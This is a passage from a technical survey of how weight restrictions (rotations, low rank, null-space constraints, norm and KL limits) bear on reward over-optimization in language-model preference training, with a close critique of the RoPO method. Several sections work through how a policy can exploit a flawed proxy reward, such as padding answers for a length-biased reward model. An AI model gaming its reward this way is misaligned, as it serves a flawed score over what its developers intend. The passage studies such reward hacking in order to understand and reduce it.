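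The distance of R from the identity limits how much the output can change, because ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖R − I‖₂ · ‖W0‖₂. A rotation by an angle θ has ‖R − I‖₂ = 2 sin(θ/2), so rotating diag(3, 1) by 2 degrees changes the output for a unit-length input by at most about 0.1, and the norm of an orthogonal update can never exceed twice the norm of W0. Qiu and colleagues limit ‖R − I‖ in a constrained version of their method, and they found training more stable with this limit.

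Experiments on image generators suggest that this distance matters more than the energy. In *ETHER*, Bini and colleagues (2024) applied random rotations of increasing strength to Stable Diffusion, and large rotations ruined its images even though they kept the energy exactly the same. They also fine-tuned the model using Qiu and colleagues' method, with and without its orthogonality constraint. When the model drew scenes from maps of labelled regions, the images' agreement with the maps was 24.5% with the constraint and 24.3% without it, although only the unconstrained version changed the energy. However, Qiu and colleagues' own unconstrained control had produced no realistic images after 20 epochs. Learning rates might explain the disagreement, since Bini and colleagues saw differences between the two versions only at high learning rates.

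### Which software versions are exactly orthogonal

The theorem requires R to be exactly orthogonal, but in some popular implementations it is not. Li and colleagues' atlas, an October 2026 technical report that classifies 382 fine-tuning methods, checks several of them against the source code of PEFT, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library. Of the orthogonal methods named in the table, OFT is the method of Qiu and colleagues, GOFT builds its rotation from turns in two-dimensional planes, and HRA and ETHER use reflections.

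| Method and version | What it trains | What it keeps exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OFT as published, or in PEFT from 0.16 with the approximation switched off; HRA; ETHER as published; GOFT without its scaling | An orthogonal R acting on all neurons | Lengths, angles, energy, singular values |
| OFT in PEFT 0.14 to 0.15; BOFT in PEFT | The same, plus a free scale for each neuron | Angles and energy, if all scales have the same sign |
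| OFT in PEFT up to 0.13; LyCORIS diag-OFT by default | A rotation of the outputs | Singular values |
| OFT in PEFT from 0.18, by default | An approximate rotation | None of these |
| GOFT's official code by default | A rotation plus a trainable scale for each input | None of these |
| qGOFT; ETHER+ | Transformations that are only loosely orthogonal | None of these |

Current versions of PEFT approximate the Cayley map, R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, which produces a rotation from any matrix Q with Qᵀ = −Q. Computing the inverse is slow, so PEFT replaces it with the first terms of a series. Li and colleagues show that the result equals the true rotation multiplied by I − Q⁴. In two dimensions, Q has one free number, q. The exact map turns the neurons by 2·arctan(q), and the approximation also multiplies them by 1 − q⁴. At q = 0.5, the approximation turns diag(3, 1) by 53 degrees and shrinks its singular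 values to 2.8 and 0.94. At q = 1, it sets all the layer's weights to zero instead of giving them a quarter turn.

Training usually keeps Q small, so a single run adds little error, but the error accumulates if a developer repeatedly merges the rotation into the weights and starts training again. In Li and colleagues' simulation, with entries of Q near 0.05, the matrix of neuron lengths and angles drifted by 0.2% after one merge, 6% after 50 and 22% after 200. With exact rotations, only rounding would cause drift.

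The exact Cayley map never produces a rotation that exactly reverses a direction, so it cannot reach R = −I in one run. This offers no real protection, because training can push the rotation as close to a reversal as needed, and merging quarter turns from two runs produces a half turn.

The theorem describes which weights a method can reach. Li and colleagues note that it does not show that keeping lengths and angles causes a model to retain knowledge, and they cite Bini and colleagues' unconstrained control as a reason to doubt that it does.

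### Low rank leaves most input directions alone

A rank-r update Δ = BA changes the output by Δᵀx = AᵀBᵀx. The output stays the same if Bᵀx = 0, which is true for a space of inputs with at least d − r dimensions, where d is the input dimension. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and r = 8, that is at least 4,088 dimensions. However, very few real inputs lie exactly in that space. A random input has on average 0.2% of its squared length in the other eight dimensions, but training determines those eight, and they will tend to be ones where the inputs that affect the reward are large.

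Low rank also constrains the singular values. If Δ has rank 1, the old and new values interlace:

σ_{i+1}(W0) ≤ σ_i(W) ≤ σ_{i−1}(W0),

where σ_0 counts as infinite. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (2025) uses this result, which it credits to a 1976 theorem by Thompson. Applying it r times replaces the 1s by r. With r = 8, the ninth singular value of the new matrix cannot exceed the first of the old one, and since most of a large layer's singular values lie close together, most of them can hardly move.

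Interlacing sets no upper limit on the first r singular values. For example, adding diag(0, 100) to diag(3, 1) is a rank-1 update that obeys interlacing and changes the singular values from 3 and 1 to 101 and 3. The output for the input (1, 0) stays the same, but the size of the output for (0, 1) rises from 1 to 101. A rank-1 update can also remove the layer's response to its strongest input direction, as subtracting diag(3, 0) from diag(3, 1) does.

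Training a large layer can also create "intruder dimensions", leading singular vectors of the trained matrix that are nearly perpendicular to every pretrained one. This cannot happen in two dimensions, but a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained LoRA adapters on ordinary supervised tasks and found that an intruder appears once the update is strong enough relative to the layer's own singular values. At rank 256, 91% of the layers they scanned in a Mistral model had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, because it spread its update over more than 300 directions and stayed far below the threshold in each. A rank limit can therefore make an update more disruptive in the few directions it allows.

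An update can be both orthogonal and low-rank. A reflection that flips one direction and leaves the rest unchanged differs from the identity by a rank-1 matrix, so a product of r reflections gives an orthogonal update of rank at most r. HRA uses this construction, and Li and colleagues prove that it can produce every rotation whose update has rank at most r, provided that r is even and W0 has full rank and enough outputs. Combining the two restrictions limits ‖Δ‖₂ to twice the norm of W0, which low rank alone does not, but the update can still reverse the layer's response to its most important inputs.

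### Null-space constraints protect chosen inputs

In LoRA, training decides which inputs the update leaves alone. A null-space constraint lets the developer decide. Collect the inputs to protect as the columns of a matrix K, and let V = W0ᵀK be the outputs that the pretrained layer gives for them. If the update satisfies ΔᵀK = 0, then

(W0 + Δ)ᵀK = W0ᵀK + ΔᵀK = V,

so the outputs stay exactly the same. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this to reinforcement learning for safety. It projects each gradient so that the update has no effect on inputs that represent the model's general abilities.

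Unlike the other guarantees about weights, this one extends to a whole network. If every trained layer obeys the constraint for the same protected prompts, the first layer's outputs on those prompts do not change. The second layer therefore receives its original inputs and gives its original outputs, and so on to the last layer. The model then assigns exactly the same probabilities as before at every position in those prompts.

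The protection also covers any weighted sum of a layer's protected inputs, but not other inputs that are close to them. Protecting (1, 0) in the small layer forces the first row of Δ to be zero and leaves the second row free, so diag(0, 100) is still allowed. An input 6 degrees away from (1, 0) then moves the output by about 10. Protecting more inputs reduces this problem but leaves fewer updates available for learning. Once the protected inputs span all 4,096 dimensions of a layer, only Δ = 0 satisfies the constraint. A developer who wants broad protection therefore has to accept approximate protection, for example by protecting only the directions in which the inputs are largest.

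### Norm bounds limit every output a little

A limit on the spectral norm, ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ δ, is the only one of these weight restrictions that bounds the change in output for every input x. The output changes by at most δ‖x‖. Two classical theorems describe how the singular values and vectors change. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013) states both and then improves on them for random perturbations.

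The first is Weyl's bound, under which no singular value moves by more than δ. The second, due to Davis, Kahan and Wedin, limits how far the leading singular vector v_1 can turn:

sin ∠(v_1, v_1′) ≤ 2‖Δ‖₂/(σ_1 − σ_2).

A similar bound applies to the space spanned by the first j singular vectors, with the gap σ_j − σ_{j+1} in the denominator. For diag(3, 1), the gap is 2, so an update of norm 0.1 turns the leading vector by less than 6 degrees. For diag(3, 2.9), the gap is only 0.1, and an update of norm 0.07 can turn the leading vector by 45 degrees without changing either singular value. This second case is a rescaled example from O'Rourke and colleagues.

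Real language models resemble the second case. The theorem is informative only for layers where the update is smaller than half the relevant gap, and before running their scans, Xie and Alanwar set a target that at least 30% of layers should meet this condition. None of their 9,840 scans reached the target. Even if the singular vectors do turn, the output barely changes when their singular values are nearly equal. In the 45-degree example, no output moves by more than 0.07 for an input of length 1. But a small norm is not evidence that a language model's singular vectors have stayed in place.

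A more practical weakness of the output bound is that small changes add up across layers. In a stack of 32 linear layers that never lengthen their input, an update of norm 0.01 in each layer can move the final output by up to 37% of the input's length (1.01³² − 1). If the layers lengthen their inputs, the bound grows much faster.

Updates with the same total norm can also do very different amounts of damage. Xie and Alanwar strengthened a LoRA update in a Mistral model, first only in the layers where their theory predicted intruders and then only in the other layers, keeping the total Frobenius norm the same. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model predicts text worse, went from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. In Qwen and Llama models, the ratio between the two cases was only about 1.5 to 1. A single norm limit for a whole network is therefore a poor guide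 to harm unless it also controls where the change goes. Wang and colleagues' norm-bounded version of LoRA sets a separate limit for each layer.

### KL limits bound lost reward, at small distances

A trust region is the only restriction here whose guarantee mentions reward. For two policies, let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward cannot differ by more than TV, and Pinsker's inequality bounds TV in turn:

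|E_π(r) − E_ref(r)| ≤ TV ≤ √(D_KL/2).

For any reward between 0 and 1, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model can lose at most 0.1 of average reward. This bound is nearly the best possible. For example, if bad answers score 0 and good answers score 1, a policy that raises the share of bad answers from 50% to 60% loses 0.1 at a divergence of 0.0201 nats. The bound applies even to a true reward that nobody can measure, and it needs no assumption about how the proxy fails.

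Useful training rarely stays that close to the reference model. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the loss, and a sharper inequality, √(1 − e^(−D_KL)), still allows a loss of 0.93. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 reaches 5.9 nats. The divergence also adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a limit of 0.02 nats on a 500-token answer leaves an average of 0.00004 nats per token. The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so a limit that caps the loss at 0.1 also caps the gain at 0.1.

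The guarantee covers only prompts on which the limit holds. A policy can stay within 0.02 nats on the training prompts and behave quite differently on others. The limit also does not bound how far the weights move. Swapping two neurons in one layer, along with the matching inputs of the next, can change both weight matrices a lot while leaving every answer the same and the divergence at zero.

### What the guarantees imply for reward

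These theorems rule out little, as a simple exploit shows. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the policy has a 20% chance of ending its answer after each sentence. Lowering this chance to 10% doubles the average length from 5 sentences to 10. The divergence is 0.37 nats for the whole answer, far below what is common in preference training. In the last layer, this only requires lowering the raw score of the end-of-answer token by 0.81. If the layer's input has length 50 at the ends of sentences, a rank-1 update of norm 0.016 is enough. A rotation of about one degree is also enough if that token's neuron has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the input. Only the null-space constraint would stop the exploit, and only if the developer had protected the inputs that occur at the ends of sentences.

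A example with two weights illustrates what limiting the size of an update can and cannot do, assuming steps so small that both rewards change linearly. Let the gradient of the true reward be (1, 0) and that of the proxy (1, 2). Increasing the first weight improves both rewards, while increasing the second raises only the proxy, by exploiting a flaw in it. Training that maximizes the proxy within a ball of radius δ takes the step δ(1, 2)/√5. This raises the proxy by 2.24δ and the true reward by 0.45δ, or 0.2 units of true reward per unit of proxy reward. That ratio doesn't depend on δ, so a tighter limit reduces both gains in the same proportion.

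Projecting the step onto one axis changes the mixture. Each unit of proxy reward gained on the first axis brings a full unit of true reward, while proxy reward gained on the second brings none. Choosing the projection by proxy reward would select the harmful second axis, because proxy reward rises by 2δ there and only by δ on the first.

We can reuse the same numbers for the small layer, diag(3, 1). Suppose the true reward depends only on the length of the first neuron, with slope 1, and the proxy also rewards the length of the second, with slope 2. The gradients of the true reward and the proxy are then diag(1, 0) and diag(1, 2). The table gives the best step for the proxy of size at most δ under each restriction.

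| Restriction | Best step for the proxy | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain per unit of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most δ | δ·diag(1, 2)/√5 | 2.24δ | 0.45δ | 0.2 |
| Spectral norm at most δ | δ·diag(1, 1) | 3δ | δ | 0.33 |
| Rank 1 | δ·diag(0, 1) | 2δ | 0 | 0 |
| Null space, protecting (0, 1) | δ·diag(1, 0) | δ | δ | 1 |
| Null space, protecting (1, 0) | δ·diag(0, 1) | 2δ | 0 | 0 |
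| Rotation | None | 0 | 0 | – |

The two norm limits produce different mixtures of true reward and exploit because their balls have different shapes, but the radius doesn't affect the mixture. The same is true of a KL limit for small steps. Its ball is narrow in directions that change the answers a lot, so it favours true reward if the exploit changes the answers more than the intended improvement does, and favours the exploit if it changes them less.

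The rank-1 update keeps the strongest part of the proxy gradient, which in this example is the flaw. If the slopes were swapped, it would keep the genuine improvement. A small rotation can only add a multiple of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (3, 0), which is one of the four directions the layer's entries allow. It cannot lengthen a neuron, so it blocks both the exploit and the improvement. If the exploit required turning the neurons and the improvement required lengthening them, the rotation would allow only the exploit.

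With purely linear rewards, the true reward never falls, so modeling over-optimization requires another term. Suppose moving away from the pretrained weights also reduces the true reward by c/2 times the squared size of the step. Along the ball's direction, the true reward then rises to a peak of 0.1/c and declines. Along the first axis, it peaks at 0.5/c, five times as high. A size limit determines where training stops on the lower curve, so it can avoid the decline but cannot raise the peak. A limit on direction can move training to the higher curve, or to a worse one on which the true reward only falls.

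Whether a restriction reduces reward hacking depends on where its allowed directions come from. Rotations take theirs from the pretrained weights, and low-rank training takes them largely from the proxy gradient, but neither source shows where the proxy is wrong. If these methods reduce reward hacking, it must be because they happen to block the directions in which real reward models are flawed, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

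## Rotating the weights: orthogonal updates in direct preference optimization

RoPO (weights-rotated preference optimization) is the most direct test of rotations in preference training. Yang and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 preprint and revised it for a 2025 conference paper. RoPO minimizes the ordinary DPO loss, but in the layers it trains, all neurons' weight vectors must rotate together, and only their lengths can change separately. The idea comes from work on image generators.

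### From image generators to preference pairs

Qiu and colleagues developed orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In one task, the model learned from a few photographs of a cat and then had to draw that cat in new situations. After 2,000 training steps, full fine-tuning produced collapsed images, and a LoRA model drew yellow fur when the prompt asked for a yellow shirt. The OFT model still generated the correct image. In another task, drawing scenes from maps of labelled regions, agreement with the maps was 27.1% for OFT and 23.0% for LoRA. Qiu and colleagues stress that OFT users can choose a large number of training steps without carefully tuning that number.

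A method that tolerates overlong training is attractive for preference optimization, where stopping too late is a large part of the problem. However, the models in the image tasks trained on real pictures without a proxy reward, so they could overfit or forget but had no flawed score to exploit.

Rotations can also require many parameters. Specifying an arbitrary rotation of a layer with d inputs takes d(d−1)/2 parameters, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096, which is half the number of weights in the layer. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by dividing the inputs into groups and rotating each group separately. With groups of 32, a layer of this size needs 63,488 parameters, about the same as LoRA at rank 8. RoPO needs even fewer because it builds its rotation from simpler pieces.

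### Does DPO crowd the neurons?

A pilot experiment in the 2024 preprint *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* motivated the use of rotations in DPO. The experiment measured hyperspherical energy, which rises as the directions of a layer's neurons crowd together, before and after DPO. The total change in energy was generally larger when the KL penalty was weaker (lower β). Energy rose in the middle and upper layers and fluctuated more in the lower layers. The rise was clearest in two sets of attention matrices, the query matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and the value matrices, which determine what information it takes from them.

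The 2025 paper reports the energy of the query and value matrices in the two lowest layers. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this energy and DPO raised it, more so at lower β. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO makes neurons collapse into similar directions, and that this collapse causes the long answers and the forgetting.

The pilot supports a correlation, but β is a poor variable for establishing the cause. Lowering β lets all the trained weights move further, so almost any measure of change should grow, including the distance from the starting weights. An experiment to isolate the effect of energy would have to hold the overall amount of change fixed and vary only the angles. Energy also falls during supervised fine-tuning, which complicates the argument for rotations. If spreading neurons apart is useful learning, as Yang and colleagues suggest, a method that fixes all angles prevents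 that learning too.

### How RoPO changes a layer

RoPO first splits each neuron w_i into its length m_i = ‖w_i‖ and its direction ŵ_i = w_i/‖w_i‖. With the directions as the columns of a matrix Ŵ0, the trained layer is

W = R · Ŵ0 · diag(m_1, …, m_n).

Training keeps Ŵ0 fixed and adjusts the rotation R and the lengths. R starts as the identity and the lengths start at their original values, so training starts from exactly the SFT model. After training, a developer can multiply the three factors into one matrix, so the model runs as fast as before.

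The rotation has three factors, R = G_1 G_2 H. The last one, H, consists of two Householder reflections:

H = (I − 2u_1u_1ᵀ)(I − 2u_2u_2ᵀ), where u_1 and u_2 are trainable vectors of length 1.

A Householder reflection reverses the part of a vector that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The product of two reflections, H, is a rotation in the plane containing u_1 and u_2 by twice the angle between them, so vectors 15 degrees apart give a 30-degree rotation. RoPO starts both vectors at (1, 0, …, 0), so the reflections initially cancel.

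RoPO's main text omits the 2 in the second reflection, although its appendix defines reflections correctly. Without the 2, the matrix I − uuᵀ removes a vector's component along u instead of reversing it. An implementation that used the misprinted formula would start training with a layer whose output does not depend on its first input.

G_1 and G_2 consist of Givens rotations. Each one turns a single pair of coordinates by a trainable angle θ,

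(a, b) → (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ),

and leaves all other coordinates unchanged. G_2 acts first and turns coordinates 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. G_1 then turns 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. Because the pairs within each factor don't overlap, a graphics processor can turn them all at once. The two factors have d − 1 angles in total, or 4,095 for d = 4,096.

Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, prove that d − 1 Givens rotations in a suitable order can carry any one vector to any other of the same length. They wrongly conclude from this that d − 1 angles can express any rotation, and Yang and colleagues repeat the claim. A layer has to rotate thousands of neurons at once, and sending just one of them to a chosen position can use up all d − 1 angles. In three dimensions, for example, two angles are enough to point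 a needle in any direction, but a third is needed to fix how far it has turned about its own axis. In 4,096 dimensions, a general rotation needs 8,386,560 angles, 2,048 times as many as RoPO's Givens factors have.

RoPO's arrangement does not even satisfy the theorem for a single vector. G_2 leaves a vector along the first coordinate unchanged, and G_1 can only mix the first coordinate with the second, so the vector can never gain a component along the third. The parallel version by Ma and colleagues avoids this by pairing more and more distant coordinates over 12 rounds. In RoPO, the Givens factors mix only nearby coordinates, and the reflections add one rotation in a single plane. The method therefore excludes most rotations, as well as every update that changes an angle.

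Training the lengths also weakens the guarantee. Like other methods with a free scale for each neuron, RoPO preserves the angles and the energy as long as no length changes sign, but it does not preserve the singular values. It does not bound the size of the update either, because the lengths have no upper limit. Qiu and colleagues had already tried a version of OFT with trainable lengths and found that it generally worked better than rotation alone.

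Yang and colleagues apply RoPO only to the query and value matrices, so the key matrices stay fixed while the query neurons rotate. This preserves the angles between query neurons but can change the angles between query and key neurons, which affect what each token attends to. For a square layer with d = 4,096, RoPO trains 16,383 parameters, about half as many as LoRA at rank 4.

### Win rates and answer lengths

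Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations, and then one pass of preference training on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by AI. They used GPT-4o to compare the final models' answers with GPT-4's on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions: AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80).

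GPT-4 judges tend to favour long answers, so the paper reports two adjusted scores. The length-controlled win rate, available for AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrects for length differences. The length-weighted win rate is the raw win rate multiplied by the ratio of GPT-4's average answer length to the model's. Multiplying the length-weighted rate by the model's average answer length therefore gives a number proportional to the raw win rate. The last column of the table uses this to compare raw win rates for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.

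| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Length-weighted win rate | Average answer length | Raw win rate (DPO = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5% | 4.2% | 790 | 24 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.7% | 10.2% | 1,347 | 100 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 8.1% | 9.3% | 1,194 | 81 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2% | 10.0% | 962 | 70 |
| SamPO | 11.2% | 13.0% | 1,156 | 109 |
| LD-DPO | 10.8% | 13.2% | 979 | 94 |
| RoPO | 11.4% | 13.5% | 1,042 | 102 |

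RoPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's and won about as often, so the improvement on this model was almost entirely in brevity. The same calculation puts RoPO's raw win rate 3% below DPO's on Arena-Hard and 1% below on MT-Bench. Shorter answers of equal quality are a gain, because padding is one of the clearest signs of over-optimization in DPO. When asked what to call it, the DPO model signed off with "Regards, Assistant", added another note and ended with a string of blank lines, while the RoPO model stopped after two sentences.

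Two methods that change the loss to control length, SamPO and LD-DPO, worked nearly as well as RoPO. SamPO samples tokens so that longer answers do not produce larger updates, and LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. RoPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.2 points higher than SamPO's. With 805 questions, a simple win rate of 11% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so this difference is too small to show that RoPO is better.

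The results look quite different on Llama-2, where RoPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were only 3% shorter than DPO's but its raw win rate was 9% higher. The gap was 21% on Arena-Hard and 45% on MT-Bench. RoPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, against 8.0% for DPO, 7.4% for SamPO, 5.1% for DPO with LoRA and 4.7% for DPO with β = 0.3. A single mechanism that curbs padding would not obviously produce shorter answers in one model and better answers of nearly the same length in another.

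The claimed improvement differs between the two versions of the abstract. In the August 2025 full text, Yang and colleagues claim gains over the best competing method of up to 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 to 4.0 points on MT-Bench, and the results table supports these figures. In the conference proceedings abstract, they claim up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 to 7.5 on MT-Bench. The 3.27-point figure is close to RoPO's 3.3-point length-weighted lead over plain DPO on Mistral, so the larger numbers may predate the comparison with SamPO and LD-DPO. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each worth 1.25 points of raw win rate, so even the smaller gains on it rest on few questions.

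### Forgetting

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, where it reached an average accuracy of 85.0%. They then trained it on the instruction data, using supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and retested it on the questions.

| Method | Average accuracy on old questions | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction and preference training | 85.0% | 3.4% |
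| DPO | 83.8% | 11.6% |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0% | 9.4% |
| IPO | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| SamPO | 84.2% | 13.0% |
| RoPO | 85.4% | 13.7% |

RoPO had the best score in both columns. But ordinary DPO lost only 1.2 points, so there was little forgetting to prevent, and LoRA prevented all of it without preserving angles. RoPO's advantage over LoRA here is that it learned more from the preference data without forgetting more.

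Other loss functions did much more damage. SimPO, which drops the reference model, fell to 70.5%, and R-DPO, which penalizes length, to 70.4%. R-DPO's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 25%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Lost knowledge alone should not push accuracy that low. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave the content of an option instead of selecting it, or replied that they did not know, so much of this apparent forgetting is a change in answer format.

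A second experiment trained the same base model on mathematics. RoPO and DPO both solved 77.3% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 75.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On ARC, a science test outside the training topic, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 57.2% with DPO, 58.2% with DPO and LoRA, and 58.7% with RoPO. Here too, LoRA accounts for most of RoPO's advantage over DPO (1.0 of 1.5 percentage points).

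### Angles or fewer trainable numbers?

Besides preserving angles, RoPO trains about 0.015% as many parameters as full DPO, updates only the query and value matrices, and uses a learning rate of 0.001 rather than 0.000001. Any of these differences could limit how far the policy moves, although learning rates are not directly comparable across such different parameterizations. Measuring the effect of preserving angles therefore requires comparing RoPO with other methods that train few parameters.

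The 2024 preprint contains the closest such control, which rotates the layer's outputs instead of its inputs (W0P instead of RW0) and still trains the lengths. It has as many trainable parameters as RoPO but changes the angles between neurons. The table averages the preprint's results over three benchmarks and two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RoPO's earlier design built R entirely from Givens rotations. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also separates lengths from directions, but its low-rank update to the directions does not preserve angles.

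| Trained with the DPO loss | Keeps angles | Trains lengths separately | Length-weighted win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | No | No | 14.4% | 1,387 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | No | No | 13.2% | 1,156 |
| DoRA, rank 4 | No | Yes | 14.6% | 1,142 |
| Rotation only | Yes | No | 12.5% | 1,158 |
| Output rotation | No | Yes | 15.4% | 1,215 |
| RoPO, earlier design | Yes | Yes | 17.9% | 1,168 |

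The answer lengths are strong evidence against the angle-based explanation. Every method with few trainable parameters shortened the answers considerably, whether or not it preserved angles. LoRA and DoRA produced slightly shorter answers than RoPO, and output rotation achieved about four fifths of RoPO's reduction. If crowded neurons caused the padding, methods that don't prevent crowding should not have removed most of it.

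The win rates are more favourable to RoPO, which scored 2.5 points higher on average than output rotation with the same number of parameters. Preserving angles may therefore help a model learn preferences. The difference ranged from 0.1 points for Llama-3 to 4.7 for Mistral, both on MT-Bench. Training the lengths made a larger difference of 5.4 points, although this is the part of RoPO that does not preserve the singular values. Rotation alone scored below ordinary DPO on all six combinations of model and benchmark.

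The ablations in the 2025 paper suggest that flexibility also matters. When Yang and colleagues removed the reflections, the method still preserved every angle, but Llama-3's length-weighted win rate on MT-Bench fell from 28.3% to 16.8%, below DoRA's 20.7%. DoRA also beat this reduced version on Arena-Hard, 15.5% to 14.4%. In the preprint, cutting the Givens rotations from four rounds to two lowered performance by 6.8 points on average. This is unsurprising because d − 1 angles are not enough to represent every rotation, and the shorter chain excluded updates that the model needed. The preprint mistakenly states that d − 1 angles are enough and attributes the drop to the network's capacity being too small.

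Controlled comparisons outside preference training are also evidence against a special role for angles. *ETHER* compared OFT with an otherwise identical method that lacked the orthogonality constraint. When the models generated images of a particular subject, a standard measure of similarity to the real subject was 0.652 with the constraint and 0.648 without it. When they generated images from labelled maps, the unconstrained method's images were slightly more realistic by the usual measure. A third method, ETHER+, changed the energy more than the unconstrained method did, yet its images agreed with the maps better than OFT's, at 27.3% compared with 24.5%.

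*ETHER* attributes ETHER+'s success to a limit on how far its multiplier can be from the identity. ETHER+ multiplies the weights by I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, so that distance is at most 2 in Frobenius norm. Llama-2-7B scored 44.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after supervised instruction tuning with ETHER+, and 42.9% with OFT, which used twice as many trainable parameters. These results show that a multiplicative update can work well without preserving angles, but they don't carry over directly to RoPO, whose trainable lengths have no such limit.

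Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, isolated the effect of orthogonality in a language model more cleanly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with a small square matrix acting on the strongest directions of each layer. With 248 directions, an orthogonal matrix scored 61.2% on GSM8K and an unconstrained one 61.3%. The orthogonal matrix needed only half as many parameters, and using the saved parameters to cover more directions raised its score to 62.8%. Adding scaling factors on either side of the matrix, which relaxes orthogonality slightly, raised the score to 63.1%. In this experiment, orthogonality helped by reducing the number of parameters an update needed, and preserving the geometry had no visible benefit of its own.

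*Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the group that introduced OFT, also reports that exact orthogonality is not strictly necessary for good performance. It replaced exact rotations with approximate ones as part of a redesign that made training up to ten times faster. None of these three studies trained on preferences, so angles could still matter more when the training signal has flaws. The output-rotation control is the best evidence on that question, and it suggests a modest benefit for win rates and little effect on padding.

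### Delay or reduction?

RoPO's benchmark scores can stand in for true reward, but Yang and colleagues report them only at the end of one pass through the data. They don't plot win rate against training steps or KL divergence, identify where it peaks, or report a longer run. DPO can peak well before the end of the first pass, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, so RoPO could score higher than DPO at the end because its peak is higher, or because DPO is already declining while RoPO has yet to peak.

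One comparison does suggest a real reduction. During training on Llama-3-8B, RoPO's KL divergence on stored chosen and rejected answers followed a course similar to that of DPO with β = 0.3, but RoPO ranked the pairs about as accurately as ordinary DPO. In the preprint, which tested the earlier design of RoPO on the same base model, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was about 50% higher than that of DPO with β = 0.3 and nearly equal to that of DPO with β = 0.1. If the KL curves carry over to the earlier design, RoPO matched the win rate of weakly constrained DPO while staying about as close to the reference model as strongly constrained DPO, which a method that only slowed DPO down would not do.

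The comparison is incomplete because Yang and colleagues measured divergence on stored answers rather than the policy's own, so they could have missed probability shifting to answers outside the preference pairs. They also did not plot a KL curve for LoRA, so the gain in win rate per nat may not require rotation. Raising β to 0.3 without retuning the learning rate or the number of steps may also leave DPO undertrained and therefore easy to beat.

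A longer experiment could settle most of this by training RoPO, output rotation, LoRA and full DPO for several passes, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and testing checkpoints against KL divergence measured on the policy's own answers. If RoPO and output rotation reduced over-optimization equally, the preserved angles would not explain the reduction.

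## How far ordinary reinforcement learning disturbs the pretrained weights

Preserving a property of the weights, as RoPO preserves the angles between pretrained neurons, can help only if ordinary training would damage that property. Most measurements of such damage come from reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

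### Most stored weights stay the same

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training and counted the weights whose stored values had not changed. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
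|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Supervised, mixed tasks | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| The same resulting model | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks (two checkpoints) | 36.3% and 38.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | GRPO, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

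*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this pattern for seven algorithms, including DPO. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 95.2% in a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures may be too high, because the paper treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For example, a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged.

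The changed weights are spread across nearly every matrix, so the updates are sparse but not low-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but can produce a full-rank update. In the smaller Tulu model, the updates had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank on average. Their singular values are still very uneven. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds one large singular value followed by a long tail, with most of the improvement in reasoning coming from the largest component.

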